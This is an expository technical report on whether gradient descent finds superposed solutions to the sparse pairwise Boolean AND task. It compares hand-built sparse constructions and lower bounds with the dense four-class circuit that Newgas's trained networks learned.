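# Whether gradient descent finds superposed solutions to sparse Boolean AND tasks

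## The pairwise AND task and what would count as a superposed solution

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training starts with random weights and changes them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in a direction that lowers a measured error called the loss.

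On some tasks, such a layer can compute many more than d nonlinear functions with d neurons, even though the ReLUs are its only nonlinear part. The standard example is logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single layer can output the AND of every pair of its inputs with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, if only a few inputs are 1 at any time and small errors in the outputs are acceptable. Each neuron then contributes to many outputs, which researchers call computing in superposition.

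In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed weights by hand that compute the AND of every pair of inputs in superposition. Their proof shows that such weights exist but leaves open what training finds, and Newgas (2025) noted in *Compressed Computation* that hardly anyone had studied that question.

### The network and the task

The network has m inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and d hidden neurons. Write v for the vector of inputs, y for the vector of neuron activations and z for the vector of outputs. Then

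y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

W contains one weight for each neuron-input pair, and b contains the d biases. The second line is the readout, a linear map with weights R and constants c, so all the nonlinearity is in the d neurons of the first line. R contains one weight for each neuron-output pair, so the model has many weights and is limited only by its number of neurons. Newgas treats the readout as a stand-in for whatever later parts of a larger network might read from the layer.

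One neuron can compute the AND of two inputs exactly. If it has weight 1 from those inputs, weight 0 from all others and a bias of −1, its activation is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 with both inputs off, 0 with one on and 1 with both on, so the neuron outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise.

The universal AND task asks for the AND of every pair of inputs, which makes m(m−1)/2 outputs. A network with that many neurons solves it perfectly by giving one neuron to each pair. For m = 100 this takes 4,950 neurons. The interesting case is a network with fewer, and the task then becomes feasible only because the inputs are sparse: s, the number of inputs that are on at once, is much smaller than m. (Hänni and colleagues allow at most s inputs on, and Newgas trained with exactly s on. The counts below use exactly s.)

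### Why accuracy says so little

Newgas's experiments default to m = 100 inputs with s = 3 of them on. Of the 4,950 pairs, 3 have both inputs on, 291 (3 × 97) have one on, and 4,656 have neither. Only the 3 pairs with both on are true, so a network that always outputs 0 is right on 4,947 of 4,950 outputs, or 99.94%. With ten inputs on, 45 pairs are true and the same network is right on 99.1% of outputs. With fifty on, it is right on 75%.

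Apart from the problem of rare true pairs, accuracy has the weakness that a network can score perfectly without computing anything nonlinear if its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1 before they are checked. For example, the formula (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4, which contains no ReLU, gives −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when neither, one or both inputs are 1, so after rounding it is right on every pair and every input.

The ReLUs allow a smaller error before rounding. No linear formula can keep its error below 1/4 on all four inputs, because its values at (1,1) and (0,0) must have the same sum as its values at (1,0) and (0,1). For AND, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The four errors must together account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Hänni and colleagues accordingly set a strict standard, under which the layer has computed the ANDs if some linear readout comes within a small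 ε of the right value for every pair on every allowed input. Gradient descent instead reduces an average error, which can be low even when errors on rare inputs are large.

The choice of average matters a good deal. With m = 100 and s = 3, the 4,656 pairs with neither input on far outnumber the 3 true ones, so they dominate an average that counts all outputs equally. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three kinds of pair contribute equally in expectation. One true pair then counts as much as 97 pairs with one input on, or 1,552 pairs with none. Simple arithmetic for the same m and s shows that the two averages rank some crude rules very differently.

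| Rule for the outputs | Neither on | One on | Both on | Mean squared error, all outputs alike | Mean squared error, three cases equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 × (sum of the two inputs) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0094 | 0.067 |
| Half the sum, minus 1/4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1,000 dedicated neurons, other pairs at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 for 1,000 pairs, 0 for 3,950 | 0.0005 | 0.266 |
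| 4,950 dedicated neurons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the plain average, always outputting zero gives a loss about 15 times lower than the scaled sum does, and a thousand dedicated neurons improve on that only slightly. When the three cases are weighted equally, the scaled sum does far better than a thousand dedicated neurons. So the weighting of the loss probably favors some training outcomes regardless of any property of the neurons, and results from differently weighted losses are not directly comparable.

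### Why sparsity lets outputs share neurons

Consider a neuron that reads ten of the hundred inputs, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It is active whenever at least two of its ten inputs are on, so it carries some information about 45 pairs. If x1 and x2 are among the ten, the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 + the sum of its other eight inputs), which is the right answer for that pair plus a disturbance called interference.

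With three inputs on, the interference is usually zero:

- If x1 and x2 are both on, the neuron gives 1, except in the 8% of cases where the third active input is one of the other eight and it gives 2.
- If only x1 is on, the neuron should give 0. It misfires when one of the two remaining active inputs is among the eight, about 16% of the time.
- If neither is on, it takes two active inputs among the eight to cause a misfire, and that happens in 1.7% of cases.

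When fifty inputs are on, including x1 but not x2, the neuron fires incorrectly 99.7% of the time, so its firing provides almost no evidence about x2.

Even in the sparse case, one such neuron's output doesn't identify which of its 45 pairs was on, but the outputs of several neurons together can. If they all read x1 and x2 but otherwise read different inputs, they share the true signal while their interference varies, so averaging them keeps the signal and evens out the interference. Averaging still leaves some error. When only x1 is on, the neurons above give 0.16 on average instead of 0, so a readout needs something more, such as neurons that read fewer inputs, or negative weights on other neurons. If each neuron reads fewer inputs, however, fewer neurons will happen to read both members of any given pair.

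### Storage, shared neurons and computing

The word "superposition" covers several things that people often run together.

The oldest use of "superposition" concerns storage. A layer stores features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three features represented as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on, a readout with a ReLU recovers it exactly, because the other two readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are on equally, the arrows sum to zero, as if no feature were on. This method also relies on sparsity, but the network only reproduces its input.

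A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, or "shared" in this report. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap. If two features are on two neurons, one each, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A network can also share neurons when it has plenty, as Newgas's trained networks did even with one neuron available per pair. Adler and Shavit (2024) note in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network that computes in superposition must have shared neurons. The reverse doesn't hold, so a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition.

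In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) define computing in superposition as implementing more nonlinear functions than the network has nonlinearities, on sparse inputs. For the AND task, that means small error on all or nearly all of the m(m−1)/2 outputs when d is less than m(m−1)/2. Newgas uses the term only for networks whose inputs already arrive in superposition, and calls a shortage of neurons "compressed computation".

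The AND task with separate inputs isolates computation from storage quite well. At Newgas's default of d = 1,000, a hundred inputs easily fit into the layer, so the network can store them without superposition, but it must compute 4,950 outputs from 1,000 neurons.

### What training could find, and how to tell

Gradient descent might find the hand-built solution, the sparse construction, in which each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs. Most entries of W would then be near zero, and the few large ones would cluster around a single positive value. The readout for a pair would use only the neurons that read both of its inputs, and this set of neurons is the pair's codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found codewords in trained networks that used 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each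 of 100 sparse inputs. Each input had large weights to only 5 to 7 neurons.

Gradient descent might also find some other shared circuit. The errors would do little to identify which one, because any circuit that shares its neurons evenly will spread its errors evenly over the pairs, so one has to look at the weights. For a chosen pair of inputs, Newgas plotted each neuron at the point given by its weights from the two inputs and coloured it by its readout weight for that pair's AND. Under the sparse construction, nearly all neurons would be at the origin without colour, and the few at the far corner would provide the whole readout. In a circuit where every neuron reads every input, no neurons would be at the origin.

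A third possibility is that each neuron is dedicated to one output, and the network drops the outputs left over when the neurons run out. W then has two large entries per neuron and R has one. The errors fall into two groups, near zero for the pairs that have a neuron and as large as if the network always output zero for those that don't. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure this split with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the per-output errors divided by their mean. In their task it was 0.999 for a network that computed half its outputs and dropped the rest, compared with 0.028 to 0.046 for networks that shared neurons between outputs.

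That number needs care when applied to ANDs. If a network computes a fraction q of its outputs perfectly and ignores the rest, with the same error on each, the coefficient of variation of its errors is √(q/(1−q)). For q = 1/2 this is 1, as they found. With 1,000 dedicated neurons for 4,950 pairs, q is about 0.2 and the coefficient is only 0.5. A network that always outputs 0 has perfectly even errors and a coefficient of 0, so even errors are a sign of sharing only when they are also small.

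Newgas found that with too many inputs on at once, some networks computed a cruder function than AND, roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Among rules of the form k(x1 + x2), k = 0.4 minimizes the squared error, which is proportional to k² + (2k − 1)² when the three cases (neither, one or both inputs on) are weighted equally. Checking the cases separately identifies such a network, since its output with one input on is half its output with both on. Newgas also saw networks whose first layer had stayed at its random starting values, so that only the readout had learned. Comparing W before and after training reveals this.

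A network may also mix strategies. The forum post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes six neurons trained to recognise the valid first-name and last-name pairs of eight athletes. A couple of the neurons each added evidence for several athletes, as in the post's handcrafted design. Others worked in twos, using an unforeseen shortcut that gave each first name a score and its matching last name the opposite score, so that any nonzero sum counted against the pair. This shortcut needs only two neurons, however many pairs there are, and involves no superposition. It works only if there is a single yes-or-no output and no name belongs to two pairs. Universal AND has neither property (each of 100 inputs belongs to 99 pairs), so this exact shortcut isn't available there, though another unforeseen one might be.

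Comparing a network's loss with the best that dedicated neurons could achieve can mislead if the weights aren't examined too. Bhagat and colleagues re-examined a network with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU outputs whose loss was lower than it would be if the network computed only 50 outputs perfectly. They found that its training targets contained a linear mixture of the inputs added to the ReLUs. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

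## How weights built by hand compute every AND with few neurons

The sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues uses neurons like the one described above, with a bias of −1 and input weights of 0 or 1. Each weight is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The design of the first layer therefore depends only on p, and no neuron is designed for a particular pair of inputs. If k of the inputs with weight 1 are on, the neuron's activation is k − 1, or 0 if k is 0.

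The output for a pair of inputs is the average activation of the pair's codeword, which is the set of neurons that read both inputs. Each neuron in the codeword has a readout weight of 1 divided by the codeword's size, and all other neurons have weight 0. A neuron belongs to the codeword with probability p², so codewords have about dp² neurons.

### An example with a thousand neurons

With d = 1,000, p = 0.2 and exactly three inputs on, each input connects to about 200 neurons, and each pair has a codeword of about 40 neurons. If there are a hundred inputs, each neuron is shared by about 200 codewords on average.

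Consider one neuron in the codeword of x1 and x2:

- With both on, the neuron gives 1, or 2 if it also reads the third active input, which happens 20% of the time. The average is 1.2.
- With only x1 on, the activation equals the number of the other two active inputs that the neuron reads. The average is 0.4.
- With neither on, the neuron needs at least two of the three active inputs. It gives 1 in 9.6% of cases and 2 in 0.8%, so the average is 0.11.

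A threshold near 0.8, halfway between 0.4 and 1.2, therefore separates true pairs from false ones. The readout fluctuates around these averages because it uses only about 40 neurons. When only one input of a pair is on, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and the readout crosses 0.8 in roughly one case in 20,000. A hundred inputs allow 161,700 ways to turn three of them on, each with 291 pairs that have exactly one input on, so a couple of thousand of these 47 million cases are wrongly read as true. All the weights are positive, so interference can only add to a readout, and a true pair never reads below 1. Raising the threshold to 0.95 therefore still accepts every true pair and cuts the false positives to roughly a dozen.

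The example does much worse under the stricter standard, which requires the output itself to be within ε of 0 or 1. When one input is on, the output averages 0.4 instead of 0, a larger error than the 1/4 that a formula with no ReLU achieves. But much of this error is a constant offset, which a better readout can remove. Multiplying the output by 0.92 and subtracting 0.235 moves the averages to −0.13 with neither input on, 0.13 with one on and 0.87 with both on.

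Negative readout weights make the readout more accurate still. About 160 neurons read x1 but not x2, and another 160 read x2 but not x1. The readout can average each group and subtract 4/3 of the sum of the two averages from the codeword's average. Both kinds of false pair then average −0.187, and true pairs average 0.667. A shift and a rescaling turn these averages into exactly 0 and 1. The only remaining error comes from the fluctuations, which are now somewhat larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. So a trained readout with negative weights wouldn't be evidence against the sparse construction, even though the readout in the proof has none.

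### What a smaller p gains and costs

With s inputs on, the readout averages 1 + (s − 2)p for a true pair and (s − 1)p for a pair with one input on. A smaller p brings these averages closer to the correct values of 1 and 0, but codewords shrink with the square of p. The table keeps d = 1,000 and s = 3, and its last column is calculated for 100 inputs.

| p | Neurons per pair | Both on | One on | Neither on | Standard deviation with one on | Expected number of pairs (of 4,950) without a neuron |
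|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 405 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0 |

At p = 0.05 the averages look excellent, but 405 pairs have no neuron, and about a fifth of the pairs have only one. When a pair has only one neuron, that neuron misfires in nearly 10% of the cases with one input on, and the misfire is as high as a correct response. At p = 0.1 almost every pair has several neurons, and the averages are still good.

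If the outputs only have to fall on the right side of a threshold, and exactly s inputs are always on, a larger p is better, up to p = 1/2, where every neuron reads half the inputs. The averages for "both on" and "one on" differ by 1 − p. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation with one input on gives √(dp(1 − p)/(s − 1)), which is largest at p = 1/2. At d = 1,000 and s = 3, the averages are 8.9 standard deviations apart for p = 0.2 and 11.2 for p = 1/2.

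With p = 1/2, the right threshold depends on how many inputs are on. A true pair has a readout of exactly 1 if nothing else is on, but a pair with one input on also averages 1 if two other inputs are on, so no fixed threshold handles both cases. Hänni and colleagues require the layer to work for any number of active inputs up to s, which forces p well below 1/(s − 1). Newgas trained with exactly s inputs on, which removes that requirement, so such training could plausibly produce neurons that read many more inputs than the theorem suggests.

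### The theorem, and why it says little about small networks

The averages above don't depend on the number of inputs, m. Adding inputs that are usually off leaves a neuron's typical interference unchanged and only raises the number of cases in which an average could be badly wrong. For fixed s, the number of cases grows like a power of m, while the chance of a badly wrong average in any one case falls exponentially with the size of the codeword. Codewords therefore only need to grow with the logarithm of m, or some power of that logarithm.

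This is why the width in the theorem of Hänni and colleagues is so small. The theorem fixes s and the permitted error ε and lets m grow. For large enough m, some layer with on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons allows a linear readout to compute the AND of every pair to within ε, on every input vector with at most s inputs on. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is far more when m is large enough.

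The proof sets p = log² m/√d, so that each codeword has about log⁴ m neurons. It then counts the codeword neurons that also read some other active input. The error is at most of order s² log² m/√d when one input of the pair is on, and at most of order s³ log⁴ m/d when neither is. Both bounds shrink as d grows, so a wide enough layer brings them under ε. Randomly drawn weights succeed with probability very close to 1, so weights that work must exist.

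The exponent 8 in log⁸ m comes from squaring a looser bound than necessary. The proof sketch derives log² m/√d for the worse case but then uses log⁴ m/√d. Squaring the tighter bound would give log⁴ m instead.

Neither version is very useful at the sizes people train. For m = 100, with natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1 (the theorem doesn't specify it), log⁸ m is about 200,000, which is forty times the number of pairs even before dividing by ε². For ε = 0.1, the formula drops below the number of pairs only at about 400,000 inputs. The recipe for p also fails at d = 1,000, where it gives p = 0.67, so each neuron would read two thirds of the inputs.

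The construction works reasonably well at this size, as the example with p = 0.2 shows, but the proof uses much larger safety margins than a small network needs. So a comparison between a trained network and the hand-built one should use actual weights, with a p chosen for that size, rather than the theorem's formula.

Hänni and colleagues also consider inputs that arrive in superposition, as m overlapping directions in a space with fewer than m dimensions. Multiplying by the matrix of these directions recovers each input up to a small error, and W can include this multiplication. But every neuron now picks up a small error from each input it reads, including those that are off, so the required width depends much more strongly on m. Their theorem gives a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas their abstract gives m^(2/3).

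A rough count supports the abstract's exponent, at least for this construction. With p near 1/√d, a neuron reads about m/√d inputs, each with an error of about 1/√d. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is well above m^(2/3). The discrepancy doesn't affect networks that get their inputs directly.

### Writing both inputs of an AND onto the same neurons

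In the sparse construction, each input connects to an independent random set of neurons, and a pair's codeword is the set of neurons that both inputs connect to. In the example, each input connects to 200 neurons so that any two inputs share 40. For a pair whose AND isn't needed, this overlap serves no purpose.

Adler and Shavit avoid this waste in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They start from a list of m′ chosen ANDs and draw random sets of neurons for the outputs instead of the inputs. In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one AND. Each AND gets a random set of neurons, called its codeword, in which each neuron is included with a probability of order log m′/d. Both inputs of the AND have weight 1 to the neurons in its codeword and weight 0 to all others, so their columns in W are identical. The bias is again −1, so every neuron in the codeword computes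 this AND, and apart from interference these neurons are either all active or all at 0.

Interference comes from neurons that belong to two codewords. If one input of each of two ANDs is on, both ANDs are false, but a neuron in both codewords receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a true AND. No threshold on that neuron can separate the two cases. Adler and Shavit therefore average over each codeword, where many correct zeros outweigh a single false activation, and write the results onto new random sets of neurons. Every false activation is then small enough for a threshold to remove. Storing the m′ averages separately would take m′ neurons, so one d × d matrix does both the averaging and the rewriting.

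The threshold needs only two further layers of ReLUs, which turn every value up to 1/4 into 0 and every value from 3/4 upward into 1. The result is therefore exact, and one can stack such blocks to any depth without accumulating error. The sparse construction gives its answer after a single layer, but that answer is only approximate.

If an input belongs to several ANDs, its column is the union of their codewords. This works if no input belongs to more than about m′^(1/4) of the ANDs. Beyond that, the columns have so many entries that two active inputs share more neurons by chance than an AND has in its codeword. Inputs used more often instead get independent random columns, as in the sparse construction, with p = 1/m′^(1/4). Lists that mix rarely used and heavily used inputs need further treatment.

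In the universal AND task with a hundred inputs, m′ is 4,950, so the limit m′^(1/4) is about 8.4. Every input belongs to 99 ANDs, far over that limit, so Adler and Shavit's method switches to independent random columns for all of them. The formula (again with a constant of 1) gives p = 0.12, close to the values that worked in the example. Matching columns therefore make sense only for a limited list of ANDs in which each input has a few partners.

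For any list, the construction needs a number of neurons of order √m′ log m′ if at most two inputs are on. More active inputs require more neurons. For three, the network contains many copies of the problem and splits the inputs at random between them, so that each active pair appears in some copy without the third input. A detector shuts down any copy that contains all three. With s inputs on, the number of copies is of order s·2^s·log m. The width of the sparse construction grows more slowly for large s. Its error bound grows like s², so for fixed m a width proportional to s⁴ keeps the bound constant.

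In their appendix, Hänni and colleagues give a similar construction for a list of about m chosen pairs. Each pair gets a random set of neurons, and both inputs in the pair connect to every neuron in that set with random weights of 1 or −1. The readout uses only the neurons where both weights are 1, which are about a quarter of the set. Because the signs are random, other active inputs lower a neuron's pre-activation as often as they raise it.

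### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit also prove that, in their setting, no design can do much better than theirs. They treat a network's parameters as a message. Suppose one architecture can compute every function in some family, given the right parameters. Alice picks a function from the family and sends Bob only the parameters. Bob can identify the function by running the network on every input. The parameters must therefore contain enough information to pick out that function, which for most members of the family takes at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the family's size.

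The family for ANDs consists of functions that compute the ANDs of the same m′ pairs and differ only in the order of their outputs. There are m′! orders, and the logarithm of m′! is of order m′ log m′, so the parameters must contain at least that many bits, up to a constant factor. For all 4,950 pairs of a hundred inputs, log₂(m′!) is about 53,600 bits.

The bound survives even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the inputs, as long as that fraction is less than half. Alice and Bob then use only functions that differ from one another on enough inputs, and Bob picks the one closest to what he observes. For this argument, Adler and Shavit use one test input for each pair on the list, with only that pair on. If they instead tested every input with two entries on, and the list covered only a small part of all pairs, a network could be right on nearly every input by always outputting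 zeros.

Turning the lower bound on bits into a lower bound on neurons takes two more assumptions. The weight matrices must be d × d, and each weight may contain at most a constant number of bits. Then d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). The construction's width exceeds this bound by a factor of only √(log m′). Shi and colleagues present the result as a gap between storing features and computing them, since a layer can store m′ sparse features with about log m′ neurons.

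For all pairs, √m′ is roughly 0.7m, so a width of √(m′ log m′) is much larger than the power of log m that Hänni and colleagues need in their theorem on the sparse construction. The two results are consistent because Adler and Shavit also require the inputs and outputs to fit into about d numbers, as they would between two layers of a larger network. In the sparse construction, the m inputs arrive separately and a readout with a row for each pair produces the m(m − 1)/2 outputs separately, so neither counts toward the width.

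The lower bound on neurons also assumes an architecture that can compute any member of a family of functions, whereas the universal AND task is one fixed function. Changing the order of the outputs in the sparse construction only rearranges the rows of the readout and leaves the first layer unchanged. In the example, the readout has 4,950 rows of 1,000 weights each, which can easily hold the 53,600 bits needed to specify the order. The trained networks for the universal AND task also have such a readout, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. Even if it did, it wouldn't restrict them much, because an 82-by-82 matrix with eight bits per weight could hold the required information.

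### What each construction would leave in trained weights

The most distinctive sign of the sparse construction would be the zeros in W, which make up 80% of the weights in the example with p = 0.2. Trained weights are rarely exactly 0, so in a trained network these zeros would appear as a tall, narrow spike around 0, separate from a cluster of large weights. A broad hump centered on 0 would not be evidence of the construction, because random starting weights usually have that distribution too.

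The biases would all be negative. Only the ratio of a neuron's bias to its weights is informative, because doubling both and halving the neuron's readout weights leaves every output unchanged. In the sparse construction, a neuron's bias is minus one times its typical large weight, so a single active input just fails to activate it.

Nonzero weights that all share one sign are weaker evidence that a network matches a hand-built construction than a large share of zeros. Most weights are 0 in both the main construction and the variant in the appendix of Hänni and colleagues, but the variant's other weights are 1 and −1. A second cluster of negative weights would therefore exclude only the main construction, while a network without zeros fits neither. Such a network could still have a readout for every AND, since Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer of random dense weights allows this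 if it is wide enough.

The readout provides a further check, because W determines the codewords, which we can use to predict which readout weights will be large. Neurons that read only one of the two inputs would have a readout weight of zero, or a smaller negative one if training has found the correction described above.

Matching columns would be evidence for Adler and Shavit's construction. If each input belongs to only one AND, the two inputs of an AND should have nearly the same columns, while the columns of unpaired inputs should overlap only by chance. If inputs belong to more ANDs, the match is partial. For example, an input with five partners has a column made up of five codewords and shares one codeword with each partner, or about a fifth of its large weights. The test therefore has to compare the overlap between paired inputs with the overlap between unpaired ones. This comparison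 is impossible on the universal AND task, because every input is paired with every other.

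## The dense circuit that training finds for all pairwise ANDs

Newgas ran the most direct test of what training finds on the universal AND task. He trained networks of many widths and compared their weights with the sparse construction. The results first appeared in March 2025 as a forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, and the paper followed in July.

The default network has 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, exactly three of which are on. Other runs used between 20 and 10,000 neurons. The readout has 10,000 outputs because each pair appears in both orders and there is an unused output for each input paired with itself. At the default width, the readout has ten million freely trained weights, compared with 100,000 in W.

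The loss is the root mean squared error, with the three kinds of pair weighted equally. Newgas also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Each network trained for 6,000 epochs, which matters because the forum version describes the pattern below as emerging "with sufficient overtraining".

### Two weights per neuron

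When few inputs were on, the networks solved the task, and the loss rose gradually as the number of neurons fell. In nearly all the networks, each neuron's input weights had settled on one positive and one negative value, apparently assigned to inputs at random. The two values differed a little between neurons, though only their signs and ratio matter. Newgas gives 0.1 and −0.25 as representative, with a probability of about 0.75 for the positive one.

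The paper is inconsistent about the probability that a weight is positive, describing the balance as "roughly even" in one place and using 0.5 or 0.75 in others. It also reports that each neuron's weights average about zero. With weight values of 0.1 and −0.25, that requires a probability of about 0.71, which is consistent with 0.75 but not with an even split.

To measure how closely a whole network follows the pattern, Newgas computed a score that equals 1 when every weight is at its neuron's highest or lowest value. The score is easy to misread because it can't fall below 0.75, and weights spread evenly between the two extremes would score about 0.875.

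At first sight, this clearly doesn't match the sparse construction. Every neuron reads every input, so the weights have no spike at zero, and about a quarter of them are negative. The readout also differs. Newgas plotted the neurons of a network with d = 2,000 by their weights from two chosen inputs. The neurons fell into four clusters at the corners of a square, and all four contributed to the readout of that pair's AND, not just the cluster with two positive weights.

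### Four classes of neuron

To explain how the circuit works, Newgas sorts the neurons into four classes by their weights from a pair of inputs, x1 and x2. Neurons in class A have the positive weight from both inputs, those in B1 only from x1, those in B2 only from x2, and those in C from neither. If p is the probability of the positive weight, the classes make up p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)² of the neurons.

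The table gives each class's activation when all other inputs are off. It assumes a bias of 0.05, which Newgas picked for the analysis and did not measure.

| Class | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Neither on | Only x1 on | Only x2 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
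| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND. Without the ReLU, the combination would always be 0, because the sums in classes A and C add up to the same total as those in B1 and B2. When both inputs are on, the ReLU sets the negative sums in B1 (−0.1), B2 (−0.1) and C (−0.45) to 0, which leaves only the 0.25 from class A.

The same neurons can supply any other function of the two inputs. Each of the following expressions is 1 in one column of the table and 0 in the other three:

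- 20C when neither input is on
- (B1 − C)/0.15 when only x1 is on
- (B2 − C)/0.15 when only x2 is on
- 4(A + C − B1 − B2) when both are on

Adding the middle two gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. The result, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C), is Newgas's formula, and it is relevant to a debate about why XORs are so often readable in language models. Adding AND to XOR gives OR. The argument works for any weights that make the four rows linearly independent. It also extends to functions of three inputs, with eight classes, though the error grows quickly.

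### What the third active input does

Exactly three inputs are on during training, so the situation in the table never occurs. Newgas treats the contribution of the other inputs as zero-mean noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. The representative values allow a more exact analysis.

Suppose n of the three active inputs have the negative weight for some neuron. The sum inside its ReLU is 0.1(3 − n) − 0.25n + 0.05 = 0.35(1 − n), so the neuron outputs 0.35 if n is 0 and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has negative weights on a random set of about 25 inputs, and it is active only when all of those inputs are off.

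If we ignore the other inputs, class A neurons are always active, B1 neurons are active when x2 is off, B2 neurons when x1 is off, and C neurons when both are off. The combination A + C − B1 − B2 therefore follows the inclusion–exclusion rule. It starts with all cases, subtracts those where x1 is off and those where x2 is off, and adds back those where both are off, which were subtracted twice.

The other active inputs switch off neurons at the same rate in every class. The next table gives the average activations for p = 0.75 with exactly three inputs on, and the expected size of each class at d = 1,000.

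| Class | Neurons | Neither on | Only x1 on | Only x2 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 562 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B1 | 188 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 188 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 62 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are in the same places as before, so A + C − B1 − B2 still averages exactly 0 for every false pair. For a true pair it averages 0.26, so multiplying by 3.8 instead of 4 gives 1. The remaining error comes from chance differences between the classes. Its standard deviation is about 0.02 for true pairs, 0.06 for pairs with one input on and 0.11 for pairs with neither on. The error is largest for pairs with neither on because it depends on the 62 neurons in class C, whose readout weights must be nine times those in class A. The readout weights that Newgas plotted were also larger in class C.

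With the three cases weighted equally, these errors give the idealised circuit a mean squared error of about 0.005, compared with 0.067 for the scaled sum and 0.266 for a thousand dedicated neurons. The idealised circuit computes nearly five times as many ANDs as it has neurons, with a small error on every AND, so it meets the definition of computing in superposition.

### How dense is the dense circuit?

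Training only on examples with exactly three inputs on weakens the comparison with the sparse construction. Subtracting the same amount from all of a neuron's weights and adding three times that amount to its bias leaves its activation unchanged on every training example. The data therefore can't determine whether a neuron's two weight values are 0.1 and −0.25 or another pair with the same difference.

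Subtracting 0.1 gives weights of 0 and −0.35, and a bias of 0.35. This network behaves identically throughout training, and about 75% of the entries in W are zero, nearly as many as in the hand-built example with p = 0.2. So in this experiment, the absence of zeros is only weak evidence against the sparse construction.

Weight decay probably explains why the trained networks learned the dense version. Among the equivalent shifts, the sum of squared weights is smallest when a neuron's weights average roughly zero, which is what Newgas found. The biases can't serve as a test, since a shift changes them too.

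The two circuits still differ in what their neurons detect. A neuron in the sparse construction is active when at least two of the inputs in its set are on, whereas a learned neuron (with the assumed bias) is active when none are. In the learned circuit, the neurons whose sets contain both x1 and x2 (class C) have the largest individual readout weights, as the codeword does in the construction. But they are active only when the AND is false, and they help only as a correction to the other classes.

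One variant in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* removed the freedom to shift the weights by mixing different numbers of active inputs in the training data. The weights then no longer fell neatly into two values. The post attributes this to different weights being best at different sparsity levels and mentions no other surprises. It doesn't address the key question of whether many of the blurred weights were close to zero.

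### No dedicated neurons, even with enough for every pair

A network with 5,000 neurons could give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron, and one with 10,000 could do so even for the 9,900 outputs that list each pair in both orders. Newgas trained networks of both sizes and found the same two-valued weights as in the smaller ones, with no sign of one neuron per output. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the whole reason these networks share them, and networks with d = 5,000 or more are by definition not computing in superposition.

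The forum version attributes this to weight decay, which would make the shared circuit preferable even though it is noisier. It suggests that weight decay also explains why the sparse construction doesn't appear, since it encourages circuits to "spread out". The paper keeps this explanation but puts more emphasis on the argument that the dense circuit has lower error than the sparse one when few inputs are on.

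A rough calculation makes the explanation plausible for dedicated neurons. A dedicated neuron needs a weight from each of its two inputs and a readout weight to each of the two outputs that hold its AND. If all four weights are 1, their squares sum to 4, and no rescaling makes the sum smaller. The total for 4,950 pairs is therefore 19,800. For the four-class circuit with p = 0.75, and with W and the readout scaled relative to each other to minimize the total, it is about 6,100 regardless of the number of neurons. The weight decay penalty is thus about three times as large for dedicated neurons.

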